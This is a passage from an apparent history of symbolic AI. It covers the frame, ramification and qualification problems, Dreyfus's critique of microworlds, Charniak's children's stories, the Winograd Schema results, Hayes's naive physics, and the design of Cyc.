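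Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson used the same idea in STRIPS, a planning program they developed at the Stanford Research Institute around the same time. Each STRIPS action lists what must be true beforehand, what the action adds, and what it deletes. The table of four actions above is in this form, and its last two columns are the sets A and D of the change rule (S − D) ∪ A. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy, since the program leaves alone whatever an action does not list. For ten blocks, 980 changes therefore replace 24,200 pairs, and with variables, four short rules are enough.

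The saving depends on each list being complete. In the telephone example, a STRIPS program would conclude that the telephone is still there because its removal is not listed as an effect of looking up a number. The program would conclude the same if looking up numbers did make telephones vanish but the programmer had forgotten to list that effect.

STRIPS and PLANNER build the assumption into the way the program operates, so a person can't find it among the statements. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, put it into the logic itself. His method takes a list of the effects of all actions and combines them into one statement for each predicate, called a successor state axiom. For "x is on y", it looks like this:

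on(x, y, do(a, s)) ↔ a = stack(x, y) ∨ [on(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ unstack(x, y)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The formula means that x is on y afterwards if the action stacked x on y, or if x was already on y and the action did not unstack them. Reiter's axiom implies that x stays on y when the hand picks up some other block, so that fact doesn't need its own axiom. The standard blocks world needs five such axioms, one for each predicate. The domain with 1,000 predicates needs 1,000 instead of up to a million, although each axiom gets longer as more actions affect its predicate.

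Because Reiter's axioms are ordinary logic, a program can reason with them even when it does not know everything about the starting situation, which a simple STRIPS data base does not allow. However, answering a question about a late situation can take many steps. To decide whether B1 is on B2 after 1,000 actions, a program can replace the question with an equivalent one about the situation after 999 actions, and so on back to the beginning or to the last action that affected the two blocks. STRIPS looks up a single entry, but it has already updated four or five entries after each of the 1,000 actions. A program that asks few questions after many actions may therefore do better with Reiter's axioms, while one that asks many questions does better with STRIPS.

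Reiter's full title includes the phrase "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". The method works if the list of effects is complete. According to lecture notes by Brachman and Levesque (2005), the basic situation calculus also cannot describe how long an action takes, two actions at once, a continuous motion such as pushing an object from A to B, or an event that nobody named in advance. Unnamed events never arise in SHRDLU's world because nothing happens on its table except what its one hand does.

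### Indirect effects

Some effects of an action follow from its other effects, and a list of the action's effects may omit them because people don't think of them as effects of the action. The ramification problem is the problem of accounting for these indirect effects. SHRDLU has a mild form of it, since moving a toy can also change what the box contains, and Winograd needed separate theorems to correct the entries for its contents.

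A general law can replace many such corrections. *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) describes three blocks that can stand at two locations, using 24 yes-or-no facts. If these facts were independent, they would allow 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. Laws about how blocks stack, such as the law that two blocks can't each be on top of the other, leave only 44. One law also supplies an indirect effect of moving a block, so the rule for moving does not have to list it.

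A law does not always determine which fact should change, however. Suppose SHRDLU's hand could lift the box, B4 was inside it, and a law required anything in the box to be at the box's location. When the hand lifts the box, either B4 rises with it or B4 is no longer in the box. Both outcomes obey the law. The rule that facts stay the same unless something changes them doesn't help, because it applies equally to B4's old location and to its being in the box. B4 rises if the box has a bottom and stays behind if the box is only a frame standing on the table. The model therefore has to record whether the box has a bottom, but SHRDLU's data base, which describes the box by its position, size and color, does not record this.

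The bridge that SHRDLU could not build poses the same problem. Removing one of its two supports makes the plank and anything on it fall, and where they land depends on their weights and shapes. No fixed list of additions and deletions attached to "pick up B1" could cover every case. A programmer can add rules for each of these outcomes, and modern versions of PDDL allow effects that depend on circumstances. The program's predictions are then correct as far as the rules are.

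### Preconditions that nobody listed

McCarthy and Hayes noticed a second gap in their telephone example. Even if the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number, the call may fail because the page is torn out, the number is inked over or misprinted, the caller is blind, the system is out of order, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. A programmer could add a condition to exclude each of these, but McCarthy and Hayes could always think of more. Later writers named this the qualification problem.

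In the blocks world, the hand can pick up a block if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. These conditions are sufficient because the designer decided so. A real block may be stuck to the table with jam, too heavy, or just out of reach, and the power may fail while the hand is moving. Adding "x is stuck" to the model takes only one more predicate and one more precondition. But the program then also needs to establish that the other nine blocks are not stuck, and the designer still has an open-ended list of other obstacles to add.

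McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding the word "normally" to the logic. A program could then conclude that dialing the number will probably lead to a conversation, unless its data base contains a statement to the contrary, such as that the telephone system is broken. They warned that the idea was very tentative. Over the following decades, logicians developed it into nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel a previously justified conclusion. PLANNER does something similar when it treats a failed search as proof that a statement is false.

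Reasoning from defaults lets a program act without checking every possibility. A robot can reach for a block on the assumption that nothing is wrong, but it can detect that the block is stuck only if someone has given it a sensor and a description of what a stuck block looks like. Reasoning from defaults also adds computation, because the program must search for exceptions before it accepts a conclusion and recheck old conclusions when an exception turns up.

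*Monotonic solution of the frame problem* shows how a program can infer efficiently that things have not changed, and extends the method to simple worlds with several agents acting at once. It suggests that the remaining obstacle may be the lack of any uniform strategy for deciding which facts a given agent can affect in a given domain. The answer is obvious on SHRDLU's table, because there is only one agent. A model of a kitchen with two cooks and a dog would need specific knowledge of what cooks and dogs can affect.

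### Good search in an inaccurate model

Asai's 2018 experiment shows the two difficulties separately. He adapted Latplan, a program that learns its own facts from pictures and then hands the planning to Fast Downward, a standard general planner. The test domain had four blocks in three stacks, with 5,760 states. Fast Downward used a search method that always finds a shortest plan if the model contains any plan. It returned a plan for all 30 problems, but only 14 of the plans were correct.

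| Random steps used to make the problem | Correct plans out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 14 | 2 |

Asai traced the failures to errors in the learned description of the pictures, not to the search, so a faster planner would have returned the same wrong plans. The figures are roughly what a program would produce if it got each step right nine times in ten. But ten problems of each length are too few to be sure, and a random walk may double back, which would make the shortest plan shorter than the walk.

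The worst cases of search are still as hard as Gupta, Nau and Bylander proved, but better algorithms and faster machines have made them rare or unimportant for blocks and many other closed domains. The frame problem in its original form has also eased, since a designer who knows all the effects of each action can now write them down once. Neither advance helps a designer who does not know all the effects. The accuracy of these lists of effects therefore matters more as domains grow, and no planner can check it using only its own model.

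McCarthy's reply to Lighthill, who had praised automatic landing systems, gives a good example of what keeps a list of relevant facts accurate. These systems did very well with conventional engineering because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and guaranteed clear. On an unprepared dirt strip, the system would have to find the strip by sight, distinguish it from a road, and deal with cows, potholes and mud. Its short list of relevant facts is correct at an airport because the staff keep the runway clear.

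## Whether small worlds can be joined into the everyday one

Nobody can keep a kitchen or a children's party clear the way airport staff keep a runway clear. Minsky and Papert planned to reach such places by building one microworld after another and joining them together. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and later at Berkeley, argued in 1979 that this would fail however many microworlds they built. He made the argument in a long introduction to a new edition of his book on AI, which he later reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). The introduction appeared again in 1981 as *From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation*.

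### Dreyfus's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A designer makes a microworld by deciding in advance which facts can matter and leaving out the rest.
2. In everyday life nobody has made that decision. Which facts matter depends on what people are doing and why, and each activity draws on many others.
3. A real activity such as trading is therefore not a self-contained piece of everyday life. People can trade only because they already know their way around the rest of it.
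4. Joining microworlds therefore gives only a larger microworld, because every piece lacks the background that connects real activities.

Minsky and Papert supplied some of the evidence themselves when they asked what a child needs to know to understand a girl named Janet, who remarks that a playmate's ball isn't very good and offers her lollipop for it. Their list included time, space, people, owning, bargaining, stealing, pretending, anger, and how to compare the value of a food with the value of a toy. They expected that new concepts would eventually become harder to find and less necessary. Dreyfus thought nothing justified this expectation, and he traced it to physics. A physicist can study a simple, isolated system and later combine it with others because the same laws govern the parts everywhere. Nobody had shown that trading, flattery and anger have common elements of this kind.

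By a "world" Dreyfus meant the objects, purposes, skills and practices that together make human activities meaningful. Children have a world with blocks in it, he wrote, but "there is no such thing as a blocks world". People speak of the worlds of business and the theater, but both depend on the shared everyday world. A theater company, for example, sells tickets, pays its actors and puts on plays about jealousy.

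Dreyfus went further in discussing ownership. Simon had suggested that a program would understand owning a box if it could recall how it got the box, check for a receipt, and respond differently when asked to move a box it didn't own. Dreyfus replied that this would not be enough, because a computer does not belong to the community in which people own things. But this objection concerns a computer's legal and social standing. A program that passed Simon's tests could talk sensibly about who owns which block, even if it could not own one.

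### What a piggy bank story leaves out

Charniak, who had helped write SHRDLU's version of PLANNER, studied children's stories for his doctorate. In *Toward a Model of Children's Story Comprehension* (1972), he gave the example of a girl who wants a boy's paints and tells him that they make his picture look funny. To explain her remark, a reader has to know that people sometimes criticize something so that its owner will give it up.

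Minsky discussed two more of Charniak's stories in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). In one of them, Jane has an invitation to Jack's birthday party. She wonders if he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy Jack a kite but has no money. As Minsky pointed out, neither "present" nor "money" occurs in the story. To reach the same conclusion, a program would need at least these facts:

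- Guests bring presents to a birthday party.
- A kite is a suitable present for a child.
- People usually buy presents, and buying takes money.
- Children keep money in piggy banks, mostly as coins.
- Coins rattle when someone shakes the bank.
- Someone who checks her savings right after thinking of a present probably wants to pay for it.

Most of these facts are only usually true. A bank stuffed with paper money would be silent too, and so would one too full for its coins to move.

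In the other story, a friend warns that Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back". "It" means the kite the girl is thinking of buying, although the last kite mentioned is Jack's. Charniak proposed attaching a rule to "present". If someone may not like a present, the program should watch for its return to the store and, if one is mentioned, assume dislike is the reason. Minsky preferred a stored description of buying a present, with a place for "take it back" in which "it" always refers to the thing bought. The program would then interpret "it" as the new kite without checking the old one.

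The return is likely because someone who has a thing normally doesn't want another just like it, and Dreyfus asked how a program could store that fact. It is false of dollar bills, cookies and marbles. But one cookie is enough if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children, though not for a marble fanatic. Dreyfus concluded that every list of exceptions would need its own list of exceptions. In a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, he also asked where a program would keep such a rule, since it is not specifically about birthdays, gifts or household objects. Minsky had noticed that even Jack might not mind a second kite, though he probably expects only one present and would get more out of something different.

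### Finding the facts that matter

A computer can easily store a million facts like these. The main difficulty is recognizing which ones explain the story, not searching through them. Suppose a program links each concept to 20 others, and the chain from the kite to the piggy bank has four links, running through "present", "buying" and "money". Following every link from "kite" for four steps reaches up to 168,420 concepts, but searching two steps from each end reaches at most 840, which takes little computation. The program would also find that children own both kites and piggy banks. This chain is shorter and just as true, but it doesn't help with the story. The program has to recognize that the chain through "money" is the one that explains what Jane is doing.

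In a later paper, *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge*, Charniak looked for a way to let a program reach the knowledge it needed without the rest getting in the way. Following Minsky, he collected statements about one stereotyped topic, such as shopping at a supermarket, into a group called a frame. A key word in the story would bring up the frame, and the program would then compare each new sentence with the statements in it. Charniak called this way of choosing frames "much too simple minded". If a story describes a street with a supermarket, a bank and a shoe repair shop, the program should not expect shopping, banking and shoe repair. He described the general problem as difficult and wrote that he would have little to say about it.

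However, the paper does show how to join two small bodies of knowledge. In one of its stories, a prankster takes everything out of Jack's shopping cart and leaves it on the floor, and Jack puts it all back. A list of the steps in shopping doesn't explain why he does this. Charniak therefore linked the supermarket frame to a separate frame for carrying things in a cart, which states that a thing has to be in the cart for the cart to carry it. The link also explains why Jack doesn't bother to put a package of gum in the cart if he picks it up at the checkout counter, since he doesn't have to take it any further before paying.

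The cart frame could serve other subjects, such as gardening or moving house. Some everyday knowledge can evidently be written separately and then joined, which weakens Dreyfus's claim that no part of it can be separated from the rest. But Charniak wrote each frame with the other in mind, and he had to specify that the supermarket's groceries are the cart's load. He did not show that thousands of frames by different authors would fit together.

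Dreyfus saw a circle here that better organization would not remove. To recognize a situation, a program has to pick out its relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on the situation. In his words, "relevance presupposes similarity and similarity presupposes relevance". In a story with well-dressed babies and new toys, for example, the toys matter in one way at a birthday party and in another at a beauty contest.

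A program can get out of such a circle by guessing and then correcting the guess. Minsky described a listener who expects one kind of story, finds no place in it for a talking animal, and switches to another kind while keeping whatever still fits. Dreyfus found this implausible as an account of people, who are hardly ever aware of trying one hypothesis after another. That is a reason to doubt a theory of the human mind, but a machine may work differently. It would still need good enough first guesses, and Charniak's key words would often have produced bad ones.

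### Domains that people have cut off

Dreyfus expected programs to do well in real domains where people could settle beforehand which facts were relevant. He cited MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's 1976 program for diagnosing blood infections and meningitis. One of its rules suggests, with a strength of 0.6, that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The rule applies when a blood sample contains rod-shaped bacteria that a standard stain marks as "gram-negative", and the patient's defenses are already weak. In 90 percent of the cases submitted to a panel of judges, most of the panel rated the program's decisions as the same as their own or equally good.

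MYCIN shows that a domain can be closed without being artificial. But a doctor still decides that the patient is ill, that the sample belongs to that patient, and that the patient's defenses are weak. Similarly, an online store's form fixes what a buyer can do, and a person handles problems the form doesn't cover, such as a parcel that arrived wet. Many activities can be cut off from the rest of life if people take care of whatever falls outside, as engineers did for XCON, the program that configured computers. Minsky and Papert's plan did not include such people, because the machine itself was supposed to cope with everyday life.

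Roger Schank at Yale tried to treat a restaurant as a nearly closed domain. His program had a "script" that listed the usual steps, such as entering, ordering, eating and paying, and general rules for disruptions that a story mentioned. Dreyfus granted that Schank could add the normal ways in which a meal goes wrong, such as an error in the bill, but argued that there would always be abnormal ones, such as a jukebox that is too noisy or too many flies on the counter. He then asked whether the waitress walked forward or backward to the table, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If the program had to answer "I don't know", he said, it understood nothing about restaurants. This verdict is too harsh, since a program might still answer many questions about menus and tips. But his questions are a good test, because any adult can answer them and nobody would think to write the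 answers down.

Dreyfus's claim that activities depend on the whole everyday world also needs some qualification. A four-year-old can understand swapping a ball for a lollipop without knowing anything about contracts or courts, so a person can grasp part of trading without the rest. He answered that children learn such details against a background of bodily skills and shared habits, which they pick up by taking part in everyday life. On this view, a child may know very little about trading, but that knowledge is still unlike a microworld. The disagreement is then about whether this background consists of facts that someone could state.

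### The replies of Papert and Hayes

Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus's earlier papers before SHRDLU existed, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of getting the technical facts wrong and of concluding from the failure of one algorithm that no algorithm could succeed. Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the small machines of the 1950s, with a theory that recognized "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He added that we can't infer how a machine has to think from how thinking feels to a person.

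Dreyfus's regress of exceptions is open to the same complaint about numbers. The person who knows about giant cookies and marble fanatics has a finite brain, so whatever enables that person to cope is finite too, even if the regress looks endless to a programmer who writes the exceptions down one by one. In reply, Dreyfus granted that one might in principle write down everything a person believes, but denied that beliefs alone produce intelligent behavior. He argued that people learn to swim by practicing, without any description of their own muscle movements, and learn to get along with others in much the same way.

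Dreyfus was less certain than his critics sometimes assumed. In 1979 he wrote that perhaps no argument could disprove the view that facts can represent the background, because any fact he cited against it would itself be another represented fact. In 1992 he wrote that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible, but he called it a research program that had reached a dead end. His case therefore rested heavily on AI's record of failure.

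That record is real, but it has more than one explanation. Dreyfus quoted a 1973 MIT funding proposal, according to which several people had been adding features to SHRDLU, but their work "has not gone very far" because the details of the original program were so complex. A plank across two blocks would have caused the same kind of trouble, even though everything in that domain is explicit and nobody needs bodily skills. Both explanations predict that SHRDLU would be hard to extend, so the difficulty does not favor either of them.

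Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the frame problem, agreed that microworlds were a mistake but blamed their size. He argued that a concept can't have its ordinary meaning in a world with too few other concepts to connect it to. He wanted researchers to write down a large part of everyday knowledge about the physical world together, still as logical statements. Hayes accepted much of what Dreyfus said about how ordinary concepts depend on one another, but rejected Dreyfus's conclusion because logical statements can depend on one another too.

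### Winograd's change of mind

Winograd's views moved closer to Dreyfus's over about fifteen years. By the later 1970s he criticized the AI programs of SHRDLU's time as much too literal, since they treated meaning as something built from words like bricks. His example was "bachelor", which seems easy to define as an adult man who has never married. Suppose the host of a party asks a friend to suggest some bachelors. A Catholic bishop fits the definition, and so does a man who has lived for years with a woman and their child without marrying her, but the host would want neither. A man who married only to avoid the draft, and who lives alone and goes on dates, fails the definition but might suit the host. Winograd concluded that people compare each case with a typical bachelor, and that no complete list of the typical features exists.

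At Stanford, Winograd began a long series of conversations with Fernando Flores, a former minister under Salvador Allende in Chile who had been imprisoned there. Winograd described Flores's influence in a Le Monde interview, translated as *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983). He said he had thought of language as a formal system until Flores persuaded him that it is a form of action. Someone who says "I will come tomorrow" makes a promise, which changes the situation between two people. A computer can print the same words, but it cannot make the promise because it is not a member of society. Winograd also said that a computer would never be able to handle every unforeseen situation.

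McCarthy annotated a copy of the translation. He disagreed fundamentally about unforeseen situations, arguing that a programmer can foresee them in general terms and write a program that reacts to cases nobody foresaw in detail. On promises, he remarked that a computer might well be able to do what it said it would. Another commenter wrote that "'never' is a very long time" and that people under stress often do precisely the wrong thing.

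In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores argued that a program works with the features of a situation that its designers chose to represent, and cannot take account of what they left out. They concluded that computers cannot understand language, and that designers should build tools to help people communicate and recover when something goes wrong. Winograd spent much of his later career on the design of such tools. In a 1991 essay he compared the techniques of AI to bureaucracy, which replaces judgment in particular cases with fixed rules.

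His testimony carries weight because he knew what SHRDLU left out as well as anyone. But his reasons apply best to programs whose rules are written by programmers. In the interview he thought it improbable that a computer could ever ask a question its programmer had not foreseen, but today's language models do this constantly.

### Learning instead of writing

By the 1980s Dreyfus had an alternative in mind, which he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They wrote that AI had begun in the 1950s with two approaches. Some researchers wrote down symbols and rules, while others, such as Frank Rosenblatt, built networks of simple units that learned from examples to tell patterns apart. The symbolic approach had won the funding by 1970. The brothers thought that everyday background understanding might well require pattern recognition, which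 networks were good at. A network's designer supplies examples and lets the network adjust the strengths of its connections, instead of stating, for example, that children keep coins in piggy banks.

Winograd's own sentences became the standard test of whether this could work. In 2012 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a contest of sentence pairs like the one about the councilmen who refuse a permit. The two sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "feared" or "advocated", which changes who the pronoun refers to. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets exactly half right. Nuance Communications, a speech software company, offered $25,000 for a score above 90 percent.

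| Year | System | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | best of four contest entries | 58% | first round of the contest, on pronouns in literary texts |
| 2017 | neural network trained on cause and effect | 70% | 70 selected from a set of 273 |
| 2018 | several language models combined | 63.7% | all 273 |
| 2019 | BERT, a language model, with further training on similar questions | 90.1% | all 273 |
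| 2020 | GPT-3, a larger language model, without such training | 88.3% | all 273 |

People score between 92 and 96 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and a model passed 90 percent in 2019. Nuance had canceled the 2018 contest for lack of likely entrants, and it no longer offers the prize.

The scores support less than Levesque had hoped, for several reasons. Some questions can be answered from word associations alone. If a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, the last word shows what "they" refers to, because pills don't get pregnant. Levesque gave this as an example of a question to avoid, but people writing questions may not notice subtler associations. In addition, a system that gets 90 percent of single sentences right may get both halves right in only 80 percent of the pairs. The questions were also on the web. OpenAI found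 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format, and marked its result accordingly.

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 new problems from which they had filtered out many that could be answered from word associations. That year's best models scored between 59 and 79 percent, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94 percent. So part of the models' success on Winograd's sentences in 2019 came from shortcuts.

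The language models of 2026 have made most of these doubts moot for ordinary stories. They can explain why Jane shook the piggy bank, say which kite will go back to the store, and answer that the waitress walked forward. Dreyfus once said he would count a computer as intelligent only if it could summarize a short story, which requires judging what matters in it. Language models now do this routinely. Charniak's stories have been in print for half a century and may be in a model's training data, but a user can make up a new one about a broken umbrella and a school trip and get an equally sensible answer, even though no programmer wrote a rule about umbrellas.

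### Three claims about everyday knowledge

Dreyfus's argument has supported three claims of different strength, and evidence against one of them is not always evidence against the others.

The strongest claim is that no machine can deal with everyday situations as people do. Dreyfus came close to this in 1979, when he tied the sense of a situation to moods, concerns and the skills of a human body. Language models learn from text, have no body, and pass the tests he proposed. One could object that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models borrow their understanding as MYCIN borrowed the doctor's. But MYCIN needed the doctor present for each case, while a language model answers new questions without one. The strongest claim is therefore false about what machines can do in conversation. A language model's answers do not settle the separate question of whether it has concerns of its own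 or can make a promise in Winograd's sense.

A weaker claim is that no set of statements can capture everyday knowledge, whoever or whatever writes them. The success of language models doesn't settle this, because their knowledge is in the strengths of billions of connections rather than in a set of statements. But it does undermine one argument for the claim, the regress of exceptions. A network of fixed size can handle the cookies, marbles and kites, so the regress doesn't show that only something infinite would be enough. It shows at most that a rule with a list of exceptions is a poor form for this knowledge. Someone could write out the network's numbers and arithmetic as a very long list of true statements, but none would be about kites, and nobody could tell from reading one what it implied for Jack's birthday. Whether a set of readable statements could capture the same knowledge remains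 open.

The weakest claim is that no set of statements written by hand can join small worlds into the everyday one. This is a question of labor and upkeep, which no philosophical argument will settle. Six facts for three short sentences is manageable, and Charniak's cart frame shows that an author can reuse some of them. But people may not be able to write enough facts, keep them consistent as each addition disturbs the rest, and record when each one matters.

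## Larger hand-built models: frames, naive physics and Cyc

From the mid-1970s, several researchers tried to overcome this labor problem. Some looked for ways to organize knowledge so that a program would need less of it at any moment. Others planned to write far more statements than anyone had before.

### Frames and KRL

Minsky thought AI researchers had been working with pieces of knowledge that were too small. The assertion (COLOR B1 RED), for example, doesn't indicate which other facts a program will need along with it. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, he proposed larger pieces called frames, which represent stereotyped situations. Charniak later applied frames to supermarkets.

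The top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation, and the slots below it hold the details. A slot can restrict what fills it, for example to a person or an object of sufficient value, and it usually starts with a default that the program uses until it has other information. In a frame for birthday parties, the slot for the present might accept only things a child would like, with "toy" as the default. The frame can also include what to expect next and what to do if that doesn't happen.

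Related frames share slots, which saves work when something changes. Minsky's example was a cube with pattern A on one visible face and pattern B on the other. If the viewer walks to the right, A disappears and a new face, C, appears. A program that analyzed the scene afresh would lose A and have to work out B again as well as C. A program with a linked frame for each viewpoint moves B to the slot for the left face, keeps A in a slot for hidden faces, and only has to analyze C.

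Minsky had no working program for these proposals. Under the heading "Apology!" he admitted that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them, and that he wrote as if it were obvious how the parts fit together when it was not. In *The Frame Idea*, a chapter of his later book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that most readers had found the essay too vague. He thought the vagueness had helped, because if he had given more detail, other scientists might have tested his proposals and found them inadequate instead of contributing ideas of their own.

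Winograd and Daniel Bobrow, who had written STUDENT, tried to supply the details in KRL (Knowledge Representation Language). A KRL programmer described each thing by comparing it with others, often from several points of view. The same event could be described as both a visit and a plane trip, for example. The language also gave programmers control over how the system built, compared and retrieved descriptions, and how it divided its time among competing tasks (Bobrow and Winograd, 1976, *An Overview of KRL*).

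A year later, *Experience with KRL-0* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1977) reported on the first version and discussed its deficiencies more than its successes. In his 1991 interview, Winograd said that KRL bogged down because it was supposed to be pleasant for engineers to write, work like human memory and have a meaning as precise as that of logic, all at once. The project ended before anyone had put a large body of knowledge into KRL, so it is evidence of how hard such a language is to design, but not of how much work it takes to fill one.

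### Hayes's naive physics

Hayes wanted to postpone all questions about programs. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto*, which he circulated in 1978, he planned a large set of axioms for everyday physical knowledge, covering support, containment, movement and liquids. The set was also to be dense, with many facts for each concept.

Two axioms about "above" show why he thought a concept needs so many connections:

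∀x ¬above(x, x)

∀x ∀y ∀z [above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)]

Two axioms for "above" might state that nothing is above itself, and that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Both are also true if above(x, y) means that x is older than y. Axioms that connect "above" with falling, supporting and pouring rule out this reading, but each introduces concepts that need their own axioms.

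Hayes tried the method on liquids, which are much harder to describe than blocks. A block remains one object when the hand moves it, but the water in a jug stops being one object when someone pours it into two glasses. Hayes often identified water by the place that contained it. He also introduced "histories", which are pieces of space over a stretch of time, such as the fall of spilled water from a table to the floor. Two histories that never meet cannot affect each other, so a program would not need a separate axiom to conclude that the spill leaves the next room dry.

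Only a small community took up the proposal. Drew McDermott, who had helped design CONNIVER and had worked in this tradition, concluded in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) that its slow progress was no accident. He argued that writing axioms without a program makes sense only if what follows from them by deduction is roughly what a person would infer, and that most everyday inference isn't even approximately deductive. When Jane shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing, for example, she decides that it is empty because that best explains the silence, though the silence doesn't imply it. Without deduction as a standard, researchers can't test whether a set of axioms with no program is any good. McDermott thought they would have to go back to writing programs and judge the knowledge by what the programs did with it.

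Logicians had hoped that nonmonotonic logic, with its rules about what is normally true, would close this gap, but McDermott and Steve Hanks had found a simple case in which it failed. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Normally a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive, but here either the victim dies or the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait. Both outcomes fit the logic equally well, so it did not imply that the victim died. Reiter's axioms of 1991 handle this example because they list the actions that unload a gun, and waiting is not one of them. They don't answer McDermott's main objection, since they don't help a program find the best explanation for a silent piggy bank.

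### Cyc's plan

Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), the largest attempt, had programs from the beginning. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat had written a program that started from about 250 hand-written rules of thumb and rediscovered mathematical concepts, but then stopped producing interesting results. He decided that a machine needs a broad stock of common sense before it can learn much by itself. He began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies. The project became a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

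Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a program can't learn by reading until it has the common sense needed to understand the text. He also argued that it can't learn much by experiment, because learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. He saw no alternative to writing about a million axioms by hand, after which the program could begin to collect knowledge for itself. He wrote that he began this work knowing that he had "little chance of success".

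Cyc's original plan of 1985 was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, in about 150 person-years. The team soon realized that encyclopedia articles were the wrong material, because they leave out what every reader already knows, which was the knowledge Cyc lacked. The team turned to everyday facts instead, for example that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

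### How a statement gets into Cyc

Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes how Cycorp's staff, who call themselves ontologists, read ordinary text and look for places where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. To interpret both sentences correctly, a program must have the information that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

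The ontologist then makes the fact as general as possible while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". A software tool can suggest broader versions by moving up the hierarchy of concepts, such as replacing "different horses don't share a leg" with "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The ontologist decides how far to generalize, because different objects can share other things, such as an owner or a price. Another tool points out existing statements that seem to contradict the new one. Someone also checks each statement by hand before it goes in.

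Cyc began with frames, but they proved awkward. A slot holds a value for one thing, and Lenat found it hard to express relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs about other people's wishes, or statements about other statements. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language that extends ordinary logic. In logical notation, "people love their children" is:

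∀x ∀y [is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)]

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could work out whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program needs six statements, including that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It combines them by resolution, the method used to show that Turing is fallible.

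The result is an argument rather than a proof, because each statement has exceptions. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a conclusion that took 100 steps would be right only 37 percent of the time. Cyc therefore gathers arguments for and against each answer and compares them. If Fred lives in the Basque city of Vitoria, he probably speaks Spanish at home, because most Spaniards do. But in this example most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, and Cyc prefers this argument because it is more specific. Early versions attached a numerical certainty to each statement, as MYCIN did. Lenat abandoned the numbers because dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules, which became unmanageable.

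### Microtheories

At first the team put all of Cyc's statements into one common pool. This can't work for long, because many ordinary facts contradict one another. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. Cyc therefore assigns each statement to one or more contexts, or microtheories. Each context has its own assumptions, for example that there is enough light and that everyone present is healthy and awake. Statements in different contexts may conflict, so Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and answer that there are none in the real world.

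Contexts also make statements shorter. If a context assumes that the year is 2023, none of its statements has to mention the year.

Cyc's contexts solve part of the problem of interdependent knowledge. To let SHRDLU build a bridge, Winograd would have had to withdraw the rule that each object has one supporter. In Cyc, an ontologist could keep that rule, and the conclusions that depend on it, in a context for stacked blocks and put a different rule in a context for bridges.

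The difficulty comes back when a question involves two contexts. Lenat and Marcus ask in which contexts Q should hold if P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another. Cyc has rules that carry a statement from one context to another, together with any assumptions the two don't share. People have to write these rules and choose a context for each statement. In a 2010 study of the research version of Cyc, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported that choosing a context could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes. At an average of three minutes each, choosing contexts for 25 million statements would take about 600 person-years.

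### Why the general prover lost its job

Cyc's designers separated the system's knowledge from its methods of reasoning. People write each statement once, in CycL. A general theorem prover could in principle reason directly from the CycL statements, but very slowly, so Cyc also stores many of them in other forms, each suited to a special-purpose reasoner.

One of Cyc's special reasoners handles relations such as "is located in". To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to chain together dozens of statements about cities, states, countries and planets. The special reasoner works out all these chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 special reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It applies the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem, and repeats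 this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

Cycorp kept the general prover as a last resort, but Lenat later noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. About ten years before the 2023 paper, Cycorp quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

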